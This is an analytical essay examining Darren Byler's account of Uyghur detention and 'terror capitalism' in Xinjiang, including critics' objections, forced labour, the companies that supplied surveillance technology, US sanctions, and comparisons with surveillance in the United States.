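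Byler argues that this system is part of a worldwide shift in policing after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He bases this argument on Chinese police journals, which he examines in *Preventative Policing as Community Detention in Northwest China*.

From 2007, Chinese police scholars took an interest in the "Petraeus doctrine", the American approach to counterinsurgency named after General David Petraeus. Its three parts are gathering intelligence on the whole population, breaking up the insurgents' networks, and winning over everyone else with aid and jobs. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the US military sent 27 teams of social scientists and regional specialists into people's homes to map residents' relationships. Xinjiang's uninvited guests later did something disturbingly similar on a far larger scale. Cao Xuefei, a Chinese scholar, co-wrote an article recommending Israeli methods for Xinjiang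 and helped translate a book by the British specialist David Lowe on gathering intelligence through surveillance and community informants.

In 2016 two other police scholars, Ji Yantao and Yin Wei, set out how this might work in China. They used the word "prevention" 58 times in 12 pages and described three kinds of prevention. "Strike prevention" meant acting first against high-risk people, such as Uyghurs returning from abroad. "Controlled prevention" meant holding suspects when there was too little evidence of a crime, and "protective prevention" meant watching everyone else for signs of extremist thinking.

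Byler applies this scheme to Gulbahar Jelilova, a Uyghur trader and citizen of Kazakhstan. In May 2017 police in Ürümchi had a detained woman phone her with a false story about a business partner in hospital. When Gulbahar crossed the border, they arrested her and accused her of sending 17,000 yuan to Turkey. They held her for more than 15 months, gave her a Chinese identity card and told her that she was now a Chinese citizen.

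Other parts of the system came from China's own past. Ji and Yin relied on neighbourhood committees that press people to inform on one another. The camps drew on Maoist "thought reform", which tried to remake people's beliefs through study and confession. In November 2016 two scholars at a Xinjiang police academy, Wang Ding and Shan Dan, proposed a "Xinjiang Mode" that would combine the US Army's intelligence methods with a "deep fusion" of Turkic minorities into Chinese culture. Byler says American forces in Iraq wanted a friendly government, whereas the Chinese state already governed Xinjiang and wanted to change the people.

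These articles prove that Chinese police scholars read and admired foreign counterinsurgency, but not that the leaders who ordered the camps were following it. Wang and Shan's article appeared only about three months before the mass detentions began, so it may have justified a policy already in preparation. China also detained far more people. Camp Bucca, the biggest American camp in Iraq, held up to 18,000, against Byler's estimate of as many as 1.5 million in Xinjiang. Byler acknowledges this difference and calls the Chinese case unprecedented, but he also notes that the war in Iraq was far deadlier, with nearly 200,000 documented civilian deaths.

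### Settler colonialism in *Xinjiang Year Zero*

The war on terror helps explain the methods, but not why Uyghur land and labour were worth taking. *Xinjiang Year Zero* explains this through settler colonialism, in which settlers take over the land and institutions of the people already there. Byler and his co-editors argue that the state works through public bodies and private companies to sharpen ethnic differences, and that this produces a colonial system at the edge of global capitalism.

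The book's three parts follow that argument. In the first, David Brophy traces how Beijing took up the language of the American war on terror, and Byler covers the police theorists. In the second, on settlement, Tom Cliff photographs the lives of Han settlers, Sam Tynen describes how Uyghurs lost homes and neighbourhoods, and Rian Thum documents the destruction of shrines. The third links Xinjiang to other places, and includes Nitasha Kaul's comparison with Indian-controlled Kashmir.

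Guldana Salimjan's chapter "Camp land" provides evidence about land that Gulzira's case lacks. Kunim Zeinolda, a Chinese citizen living in Kazakhstan, went back to Xinjiang to sort out her pension, and officials took her documents. They offered to return her passport if she gave up the pension and her family's two hectares of farmland, and she did. An anonymous police assistant also described a Hui village that protested in 2016 when the government seized land for a police station and a hospital. Police arrested about 150 people and sent them to the camps without trial. These accounts show officials using detention, or the threat of it, to take land, but not how often they did so.

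The editors also want to avoid two habits in arguments about China: "essentialism", which means treating the camps as something only a Communist dictatorship could produce, and "whataboutism", which means dismissing criticism of China because Western countries have done similar things. They are right that both are poor substitutes for looking at what happened. But rejecting essentialism doesn't settle how much the Communist Party matters, and the strongest criticism of the theory concerns that question.

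### Does the theory play down the Party?

Heß notes that the word "communism" does not appear in the index of *Terror Capitalism*. In his view, the book attributes the oppression to abstract economic forces, although Party leaders decided to launch the People's War on Terror in 2014 and to intensify it from late 2016. He adds that the repression of Uyghurs began in the 1950s, when China was hardly capitalist, and that even the names in Byler's own account, such as "People's Convenience Police Station", sound communist. Heß suspects that Byler shares a reluctance among left-leaning Western intellectuals to blame communism for its crimes, and proposes the term "communist terror state capitalism" instead.

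Byler had already answered much of this before the book came out, when Made in China Journal asked whether he was playing down the role of the Chinese authorities. He said that the camps "likely would not have been possible" without Xi Jinping, the regional leaders Chen Quanguo and Zhu Hailun, and the party-state. But he argued that blaming only the leaders hides the economic conditions that created the conflict and keep it going. In his account, Uyghurs resisted the 1990s settlement of Xinjiang, the state described their resistance as terrorism, and companies found a market in the security campaign.

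He also worries that talk of "state terror" encourages a new Cold War in which China looks uniquely evil and surveillance in the United States goes unnoticed. That concern is a fair reason to choose words carefully, but it is not evidence about what caused the camps.

Byler told Ke in October 2023 that the colonial project began in the 1950s under what the scholar Grace Zhou calls "settler socialism", and that capitalism radically accelerated it in the 1990s and 2000s. This answer is reasonable, but it limits the theory to a later phase of Chinese rule, so terror capitalism cannot explain the origins of that rule. The theory also does not explain well why mass detention began when it did, because markets had already been transforming Xinjiang for more than two decades. Andrea Pitzer's preface to *Xinjiang Year Zero* is more balanced. She distinguishes Soviet camps, which tried to remould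 people through labour and study, from colonial camps, which targeted ethnic groups, and says that China has borrowed from both.

Heß's other objections concern language. Byler saw signs in Ürümchi advertising honey, rice and wheat as *yärlik*, or "local", and read them as a claim to a Native community and a sacred landscape. Heß thinks they meant only that the food came from the region. He also says that a phrase Byler translates as "think for themselves" means "I think that it's myself". These are serious problems for a book that bases concepts on Uyghur words. They matter much less for its account of the factories, where Byler relies on Chinese documents and on workers describing their pay.

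Heß is less convincing when he objects to calling Uyghurs "Native" on the grounds that the name "Uyghur" came into systematic use only in the 1920s. A people can be much older than its official name, and Uyghurs were already the large majority in Xinjiang when most Han settlers arrived.

### Women and social reproduction

Loizeaux admires the book but finds Uyghur women largely missing from it, apart from Byler's argument that when the city devalues Uyghur men, Uyghur women lose even more. She accepts that a male researcher had less access to women but still wonders what they would have said.

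She also questions his use of "social reproduction". Feminist scholars usually use the term for the unpaid work, mostly done by women, of bearing, feeding and caring for wage workers. Byler extends it to what Uyghurs do to keep their identity alive, including men's trades and their close friendships. Loizeaux sees value in this but worries that it obscures gender's role in capitalism. Madiha Tahir raises a related difficulty in a set of reviews for the journal *Antipode*. Lu's summary of her point, in *Book Review Forum*, is that movements against colonial rule have sometimes had a troubled relationship with patriarchal ideas of tradition.

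Byler's later work on factories partly fills the gap. Gulzira and Dina are central to it, and he finds that employers often seem to prefer women. Officials also assign mothers of young children to small "satellite factories" near their villages and put the children in daycare, while many of the fathers are in camps or working in the city. The state thus takes over childcare to free women for factory work, which is social reproduction in the original sense. The theory would be stronger if it started from these women as well as the men in Ürümchi.

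### Politics or profit

Several researchers agree with Byler that the labour is forced but disagree with him about why. Zenz, quoted in The Trumpet's *China Continues Forced Labor Against Uyghurs*, says the state's goals are "primarily political". In *The conceptual evolution of poverty alleviation through labour transfer* (2023), he finds that from 2014 officials treated Uyghur underemployment as a threat to stability and national security. The Helena Kennedy Centre for International Justice's *Forced Labor in the Uyghur Region* puts control first among its explanations and describes compulsory labour as a way for the Party to neutralise threats to its authority.

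Zenz also distinguishes two systems. One sends former detainees to factories, as happened to Gulzira. The other, which the government calls poverty alleviation, assigns jobs to villagers who were never in a camp. Gulzira's industrial park used both, since 1,805 farmers and herders had started work there in August 2017. Witnesses in Zenz's research said that people who refused such jobs went to the camps, according to The China Project's *When ‘poverty alleviation’ means forced labor for Uyghurs*. Their testimony shows coercion but is consistent with either motive.

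Byler's position has shifted a little. He told Made in China Journal that the work is "primarily about extracting maximal profits", but in *The Camp Fix* he gives politics and profit more equal weight. The title adapts the geographer Ruth Wilson Gilmore's "prison fix", her argument that California built prisons to make use of idle money, land and workers. Byler thinks the camps similarly helped China with two problems: a minority the state saw as a threat, and rising wages in its eastern factories. The government planned to move more than a million textile and garment jobs to Xinjiang by 2023. In late 2018 the region's development commission called the camps a "carrier" of the economy.

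The most useful evidence on whether the main aim was control or profit would be the orders that officials received and factory accounts with the subsidies taken out. The aim was probably control if officials kept assigning people to factories that lost money, and profit if they let people go home whenever no employer wanted them.

The evidence already public points towards control. The state paid employers 5,000 yuan over three years for each worker they trained, or about 139 yuan a month, nearly a quarter of Gulzira's promised wage. It also covered shipping costs worth up to 4 percent of sales. The order of events also points towards control. BuzzFeed News identified more than 21 million square feet of factory buildings at detention sites, two-thirds of it built in 2018, after the mass detentions had begun.

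If exports were the main purpose of the labor transfers, officials should have assigned fewer workers after June 2022, when a US law restricting imports linked to Xinjiang took effect. But Zenz (2024), in *Forced Labor in the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region*, found that transfers in 2023 were higher than the year before and exceeded state quotas. This is not decisive, because factories could sell in China or other countries.

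Profit still explains a good deal. The glove company's factory in Ghulja had more than 600 workers by the end of 2018, while its parent factory in eastern China had fewer than 200, and Wang reported more than $6 million in sales since 2017. Cheap labour and subsidies gave companies like his a reason to come and stay. They do not explain why the state locked up so many people, and Zenz's account is stronger than Byler's on that question.

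## The companies that supply the technology and the limits Byler wants

Security contracts in Xinjiang brought in some of China's best-known AI companies. According to Byler's 2020 New Lines Institute report, *The Global Implications of "Re-education" Technologies in Northwest China*, the region's market for security and information technology was worth an estimated $8 billion by 2018, and close to 1,400 private firms were competing for it. The table gives his account of nine suppliers, mostly from that report and his 2023 slides for New Mexico legislators.

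| Company | What it supplied, according to Byler |
|---|---|
| Hikvision | "Safe City" camera networks in Uyghur-majority areas, under contracts worth nearly $300 million |
| Dahua | Surveillance systems supporting the camps and checkpoints, for more than $900 million in 2017 |
| SenseTime | Face surveillance of more than 2.5 million people, through a joint venture called SenseNets |
| Megvii | Video analysis and tools for "smart camps" |
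| Yitu | Automatic detection of Uyghur faces, using a database of 1.5 billion faces |
| CloudWalk | Similar attempts to detect Uyghur faces |
| iFlytek | Software that transcribes Uyghur speech and translates it into Chinese |
| Meiya Pico | Tools that recover and search data on phones |
| Landasoft | Software that combines police data |

The evidence for SenseTime is fairly direct, because a company spokesperson said its software was "being used in Xinjiang" and had received "some good feedback". Byler's report originally attributed this admission to Megvii, but he corrected it after the journalist Kai Strittmatter pointed to SenseTime.

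Much of the other evidence comes from contracts and advertising. Citing the China scholar James Leibold, Byler warns that the systems probably did much less than the companies advertised. The state also froze some projects in late 2017, so a company may have received less than its contract was worth.

Byler told the Los Angeles Review of Books that the large companies defend these contracts as a patriotic duty, much as Amazon and Google defend their work for the American military and police. He thinks they also want long-term profit and an advantage over competitors.

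### Landasoft and its American software

Landasoft is based in Shanghai and builds its systems with open-source software from the American company Oracle, Byler says in *Handout on AI Concerns for Personal Freedoms and Government Misuse*, which accompanied his New Mexico talk.

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, investigated Landasoft in much more detail. Kang (2025) reports in *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* that AP had tens of thousands of leaked emails and databases from a Chinese surveillance company. FIPA's *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* identifies the company as Landasoft. AP journalists also read government contracts and interviewed more than 100 engineers, officials, police officers and others.

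AP found that Landasoft began by selling i2, an IBM program that police use to analyse data about suspects. By 2015 it was offering Xinjiang police its own version. A Landasoft project manager confirmed in an email that the company had based its platform on i2. Landasoft signed contracts with the police that autumn, and AP found that its software powered the IJOP.

Landasoft did not respond to AP. IBM said it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014, has barred sales to police in Xinjiang and Tibet since 2015, and has no record of selling i2 to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau. AP reports that leaked emails show IBM's agents in China sold i2 to Xinjiang police. Both accounts could be true, since a sale by an agent might not appear in IBM's records.

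AP also found server and database software from Oracle and Microsoft in Xinjiang's policing systems, so Byler was right about Oracle, although IBM seems to have mattered more to Landasoft's main product. If the Oracle software was open-source, as he says, Landasoft could have used it without Oracle knowing. Oracle did not comment on the record. Microsoft said that, as far as it could establish, it had not knowingly supplied Chinese police or military buyers when China upgraded its national policing system, but that leaves open how its software reached Xinjiang.

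A 2019 Dell advertisement also supports Byler's account of Yitu. It promoted a laptop for Chinese police, made with Yitu, that offered "all-race recognition". Dell told AP that it conducts "rigorous due diligence" to comply with export controls. The Xinjiang government said it uses surveillance against terrorism and crime and does not target any ethnic group.

AP's investigation is only partly independent of Byler's work, because both rely on leaked Landasoft files. AP's interviews and contracts add separate evidence, and they weaken one of his claims. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that Chinese police data make face-recognition algorithms "extremely precise", but a former Xinjiang police officer told AP that cameras often misidentified people. Landasoft's emails also show engineers rushing to fix a bug so that police could release hundreds of people wrongly classed as high-risk.

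Byler says Meiya Pico and similar companies adapted their phone scanners from systems made by the Israeli company Cellebrite. He told Ke that Chinese contractors bought foreign equipment and then developed their own versions. AP's main article and its list of detailed findings do not mention Cellebrite, so they are not evidence for or against this claim.

### "Behind Seattle Stands Xinjiang"

Byler's title for the conclusion of *In the Camps* echoes a line by the historian Jason Moore, "behind Manchester stands Mississippi", which Byler quotes in The Nation's *How "Terror Capitalism" Links Uyghur Oppression to the Global Economy*. Moore meant that Manchester's nineteenth-century textile industry depended on cotton picked by enslaved people in Mississippi. Byler suggests that Seattle's technology industry has a similar connection to Xinjiang.

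Byler's main example is Megvii. In the mid-2010s former cofounders of Microsoft Research Asia, Microsoft's research laboratory in China, became important investors and executives at Megvii. The company also had a research office near Microsoft's campus outside Seattle, staffed by University of Washington graduates. Byler says that engineers in Seattle used a dataset from the university to help train some of the face-recognition systems in Xinjiang. By 2017 Megvii was supplying automated surveillance to police across China, including in Xinjiang.

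Chinese surveillance companies also sell to American ones. In April 2020 Amazon received 1,500 heat-sensing cameras, worth about $10 million, from Dahua and planned to put many of them in warehouses to find workers with possible Covid-19 symptoms. Some went to other buyers, including IBM and Chrysler.

Seattle's links to Xinjiang do not make it dependent on the region in the way Manchester depended on cotton. Amazon could have bought cameras elsewhere, and in the Megvii case people and research mostly moved from Seattle towards Xinjiang. Byler partly recognises this when he says that Xinjiang stands "both behind and in front of Seattle". The links also involve very different degrees of responsibility. A university has little control over where its graduates work, whereas Amazon received its cameras from Dahua six months after the US government had blacklisted Dahua over Xinjiang.

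The Commerce Department's blacklist, the Entity List, restricts exports to the companies on it, so it did not stop Amazon from buying Dahua's cameras. Byler describes the list more or less this way in his 2023 handout, but in his 2020 report he writes too broadly that it banned Dahua from buying or selling in the United States.

### Did police data help companies build commercial products?

If Byler is right, companies gained more from Xinjiang than the value of their contracts, because police data helped them build products to sell elsewhere. He writes in his handout that Chinese face-recognition companies build commercial applications within two years of winning state security contracts. He cites *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) for this.

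The three economists collected information on firms and police contracts across China's face-recognition industry. They estimated how much data each contract offered based on how much surveillance video the local police could collect. Their "triple-differences" design compared changes over time across two groupings at once, so that trends common to all the firms cancelled out. Firms that won contracts with a lot of data later developed substantially more commercial AI software than firms whose contracts offered little data.

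In the 2021 version of their paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman explain this by firms' ability to reuse data. A company can use the same face data to improve both a police system and, for example, a program for shops. They warn that this may help growth while distorting innovation and violating civil liberties.

The study is good evidence that data from police contracts helped companies develop commercial software. It is less informative about the role of the money, because contracts that provided little data also paid companies. It also covers all of China, so it cannot show that data from Uyghurs, let alone detainees, ended up in a particular product.

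Byler told the Los Angeles Review of Books that product development is "an opaque process" and that researchers can only infer what happened from what companies sold alongside and after their security products. He notes that Dahua, which used Yitu's algorithms in "smart camp" systems in Xinjiang, also sold "smart campus" systems to primary schools in eastern China. Although the products are similar, Dahua could have developed both from the same earlier technology without first testing it on detainees.

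### What sanctions have done

The US Commerce Department put eight technology companies on the Entity List in October 2019 over the detentions in Xinjiang, and eight more, along with a textile company, in May 2020. The companies included Hikvision, SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek. Byler found that the companies had to look elsewhere for parts or use intermediaries, but that many still sold consumer products in the United States.

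Sales of American technology to China's surveillance system slowed considerably from 2019, according to AP. By then Chinese companies could build on what they had already bought, or replace it. But Dell and VMware, then its subsidiary, still sold cloud software and storage to police in Tibet and Xinjiang, or to organisations supplying them with data, as late as 2022. In October 2025 AP reported that the US government had allowed and even helped American companies to sell surveillance technology to China.

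*Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), a C4ADS study published in September, provides the most recent evidence. It draws on C4ADS's collection of purchasing records from Xinjiang and three other regions. According to *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026), C4ADS searched the records for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "biometrics", and flagged contracts containing at least two. A contract with only one term might be an order for school computers or traffic lights.

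Police were listed as the buyer in 55 of the 368 contracts found in Xinjiang. The most frequent suppliers were a local company, Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology, with 14 contracts, and the regional branch of China Mobile, with 10. Across the four regions, Hikvision and Uniview, both under sanctions, were still major manufacturers of the equipment. Kondi concludes that sanctions on manufacturers have less effect as China's own industry grows, and recommends measures aimed at distributors and end users as well.

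The sanctions have clearly not closed the Chinese market to these companies, but it is harder to tell whether they reduced sales. Tatlow and Feng say the study's main set of Xinjiang records begins in September 2020. That is almost a year after the first listings, so the set has no earlier records for comparison. The most sensitive contracts may also be missing from public websites.

Export controls have a different weakness, because a school can run face recognition on fairly ordinary computers. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026) describes a 2024 contract in which a Bingtuan-run vocational school in Yanqi ordered a surveillance system for 796,900 yuan, or about $113,000. The system included 15 Hikvision face-recognition devices for the canteen and building entrances, and would send staff a photograph when a student broke curfew. The contract specified graphics cards from the American companies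 Nvidia and AMD that were too weak to fall under US controls on AI chips, so tighter limits on the most advanced chips would make little difference here.

The companies also sell abroad. Byler says that Megvii, Yitu and SenseTime market their algorithms for policing in as many as 100 countries, and his New Mexico slides cite a report on Hikvision and Dahua systems in Mexican border cities. Meiya Pico trains foreign police forces, according to Tibet Watch's *A Long Shadow*. Buying these cameras does not give a city Xinjiang's camps, laws or huge police workforce, and a government's institutions heavily affect what it can do with the technology. This is also an issue in Byler's argument about "authoritarian lock-in".

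### Authoritarian lock-in

Byler presented this argument to the New Mexico legislators in July 2023. He started with predictive policing, the use of AI to forecast crimes. Critics most often attack it as racial profiling disguised as technology. The lock-in objection is that authoritarian governments can use such predictions to "eliminate morally legitimate activities that threaten their exercise of power". They also need antidemocratic laws to do this.

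Byler argued that deliberate malicious use of surveillance technology is "not significantly different" from misuse by democratic governments. Studies show that these tools put unjustified burdens on minorities in democracies too. Some people respond by avoiding hospitals, schools and banks. Sarah Brayne, a sociologist who studied the Los Angeles police, calls this "system avoidance". Byler concluded that anyone evaluating the harms should ask who benefits from the technology.

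The handout gives no source for the lock-in objection, so it is unclear whether the objection is Byler's own. It also does not explain why the regime would be locked in. Presumably, a government that can stop protests and independent organisations early also removes the people who might have forced it to change.

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Using about a decade of data from across China, they found that local governments bought more face-recognition technology after unrest, and that these purchases then reduced unrest. This falls far short of showing that the technology makes a regime permanent.

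Byler also said that "for now" the system in Xinjiang requires an army of coerced grid workers. Those workers are a weakness for the state because they can quit, flee abroad as Baimurat did, or leak files. Byler told Made in China Journal that many of the leaked documents came from Han people who wanted to expose what the state had done in their name. If software replaced most of these workers, fewer people could expose or obstruct the system, and lock-in would become more likely.

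### The limits of prediction

The political researchers Anastasopoulos and Lian argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) that AI cannot give a government this much control. Like a face-recognition alarm, any system that predicts who is dangerous needs a threshold. A low threshold flags innocent people and makes them resentful, while a high one misses real opponents.

Better software can still flag far more innocent people than real threats, because real threats are rare. Suppose that one person in 10,000 is a threat and that the system classifies 99 percent of people correctly, whether or not they are threats. In a city of a million, it would flag 99 of the 100 real threats, along with 9,999 innocent people. Only about 1 percent of those flagged would be dangerous. People also learn to avoid whatever the system flags, and officials distort the data to please their superiors.

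The two researchers use China's Covid-19 policy as their main example. Health-code apps wrongly sent people into quarantine, and officials in Henan reportedly turned the codes of bank depositors red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Public anger grew until protests broke out in several cities in November 2022, and the government abruptly relaxed its controls.

The arithmetic is right, but the political argument applies poorly to Xinjiang. It holds only if a government faces consequences for pursuing innocent people. The false alarms there fell mostly on a minority with no political power, and police treated them as proof of guilt. Nureli Abliz, a former engineer for the Xinjiang government, told AP that officials "thought it better to grab thousands of innocents" than to let one criminal escape.

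Anastasopoulos and Lian also accept that AI works much better at recognising people the state has already identified, as Xinjiang's checkpoints do. Their argument therefore gives more reason to doubt lock-in across China than to doubt that the state can keep controlling the Uyghurs.

### Ankle monitors in the United States

Byler draws on the work of the anthropologist Carolina Sanchez Boe to show how surveillance technology can be misused in a democracy. They wrote about the subject together in the *Guardian* in 2020, and he returned to it in *The Nation* in 2021. Sanchez Boe studied asylum seekers whom US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had released from detention with GPS ankle monitors. Watch lists stopped them from travelling, and ICE increasingly required them to scan their faces with an app.

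A Guatemalan woman told Sanchez Boe she feared ICE was using ankle monitors to find where undocumented migrants gathered. Three weeks later, ICE raided a poultry plant in Mississippi and arrested 680 workers. A court affidavit showed that agents had relied on location data from the monitors of women who worked there.

Byler places these migrants and the Uyghurs on "the same continuum of unfreedom", but says American surveillance pushes people to the margins, while the system in Xinjiang holds them in place to exploit their labor. The affidavit is strong evidence that agents used the monitors for much more than tracking the people wearing them.

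Byler's claim that malicious use and misuse do not differ significantly is too strong. If lock-in requires antidemocratic laws, as he says, a country with independent courts and real elections has some protection against it. Its government may do serious harm, but journalists can report it, judges can stop it and voters can remove those responsible. In his handout, Byler calls legal safeguards the "primary difference" between the two settings, though he warns that AI is outpacing them.

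The claim is more convincing for people those safeguards barely protect. Asylum seekers cannot vote, and many have good reason to fear going to court. An American election may eventually change the policy, but that does little for someone ICE has already deported.

### Rules for the least protected

At a checkpoint in Kashgar in April 2018, a police contractor mistook Byler for a Uyghur, asked for his ID and remarked on his beard, one of the official signs of extremism. An officer questioned him and let him go because he had an American passport. Byler told Made in China Journal that digital surveillance is "disconcerting but not dire" for protected citizens like him, but that it can determine the whole course of life for Uyghurs and for undocumented immigrants in the United States. He therefore wants designers and regulators to start from the position of those groups.

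A sensible way to test a rule is to ask whether it protects the people a mistake would hurt most, because such a rule will usually protect everyone else as well. Most citizens might accept a face-recognition system with a small error rate because a mistake would delay them by a few minutes. For someone whom police can detain without trial, the same mistake could lead to months in a cell.

Byler supports boycotts of Chinese companies involved in the camps and of American companies that support the US police and military, but only as a "short-term tactic". He thinks refusing to do business with them is morally right but will not change how surveillance works. The results of sanctions so far support his view, since Hikvision still has a large market in China.

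For the longer term, Byler wants "clear and enforceable limits" on what data organisations can collect and for what purpose. He does not think surveillance is always wrong, and calls his own fieldwork a form of it. He judges it by who is watching, what they are watching and why.

In 2020 Byler called on the United States and its allies to ban involuntary biometric and data surveillance everywhere, with penalties for violations. A year later he said that "simply banning algorithmic tools" was not the answer. The two positions are compatible if he wants to ban this use of the technology rather than the technology itself. But he does not say whether police could still use face recognition to find a murder suspect or a missing child, which a workable law would need to specify.

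It is also unclear how a universal ban would work in Xinjiang, where the government would have to enforce it and is also the companies' main customer. Limits on what surveillance data can be used for are more realistic in democracies, where courts can enforce them. For example, a law that allowed ankle-monitor data to be used only to check whether asylum seekers keep their appointments would have barred ICE from using it to plan the Mississippi raid.
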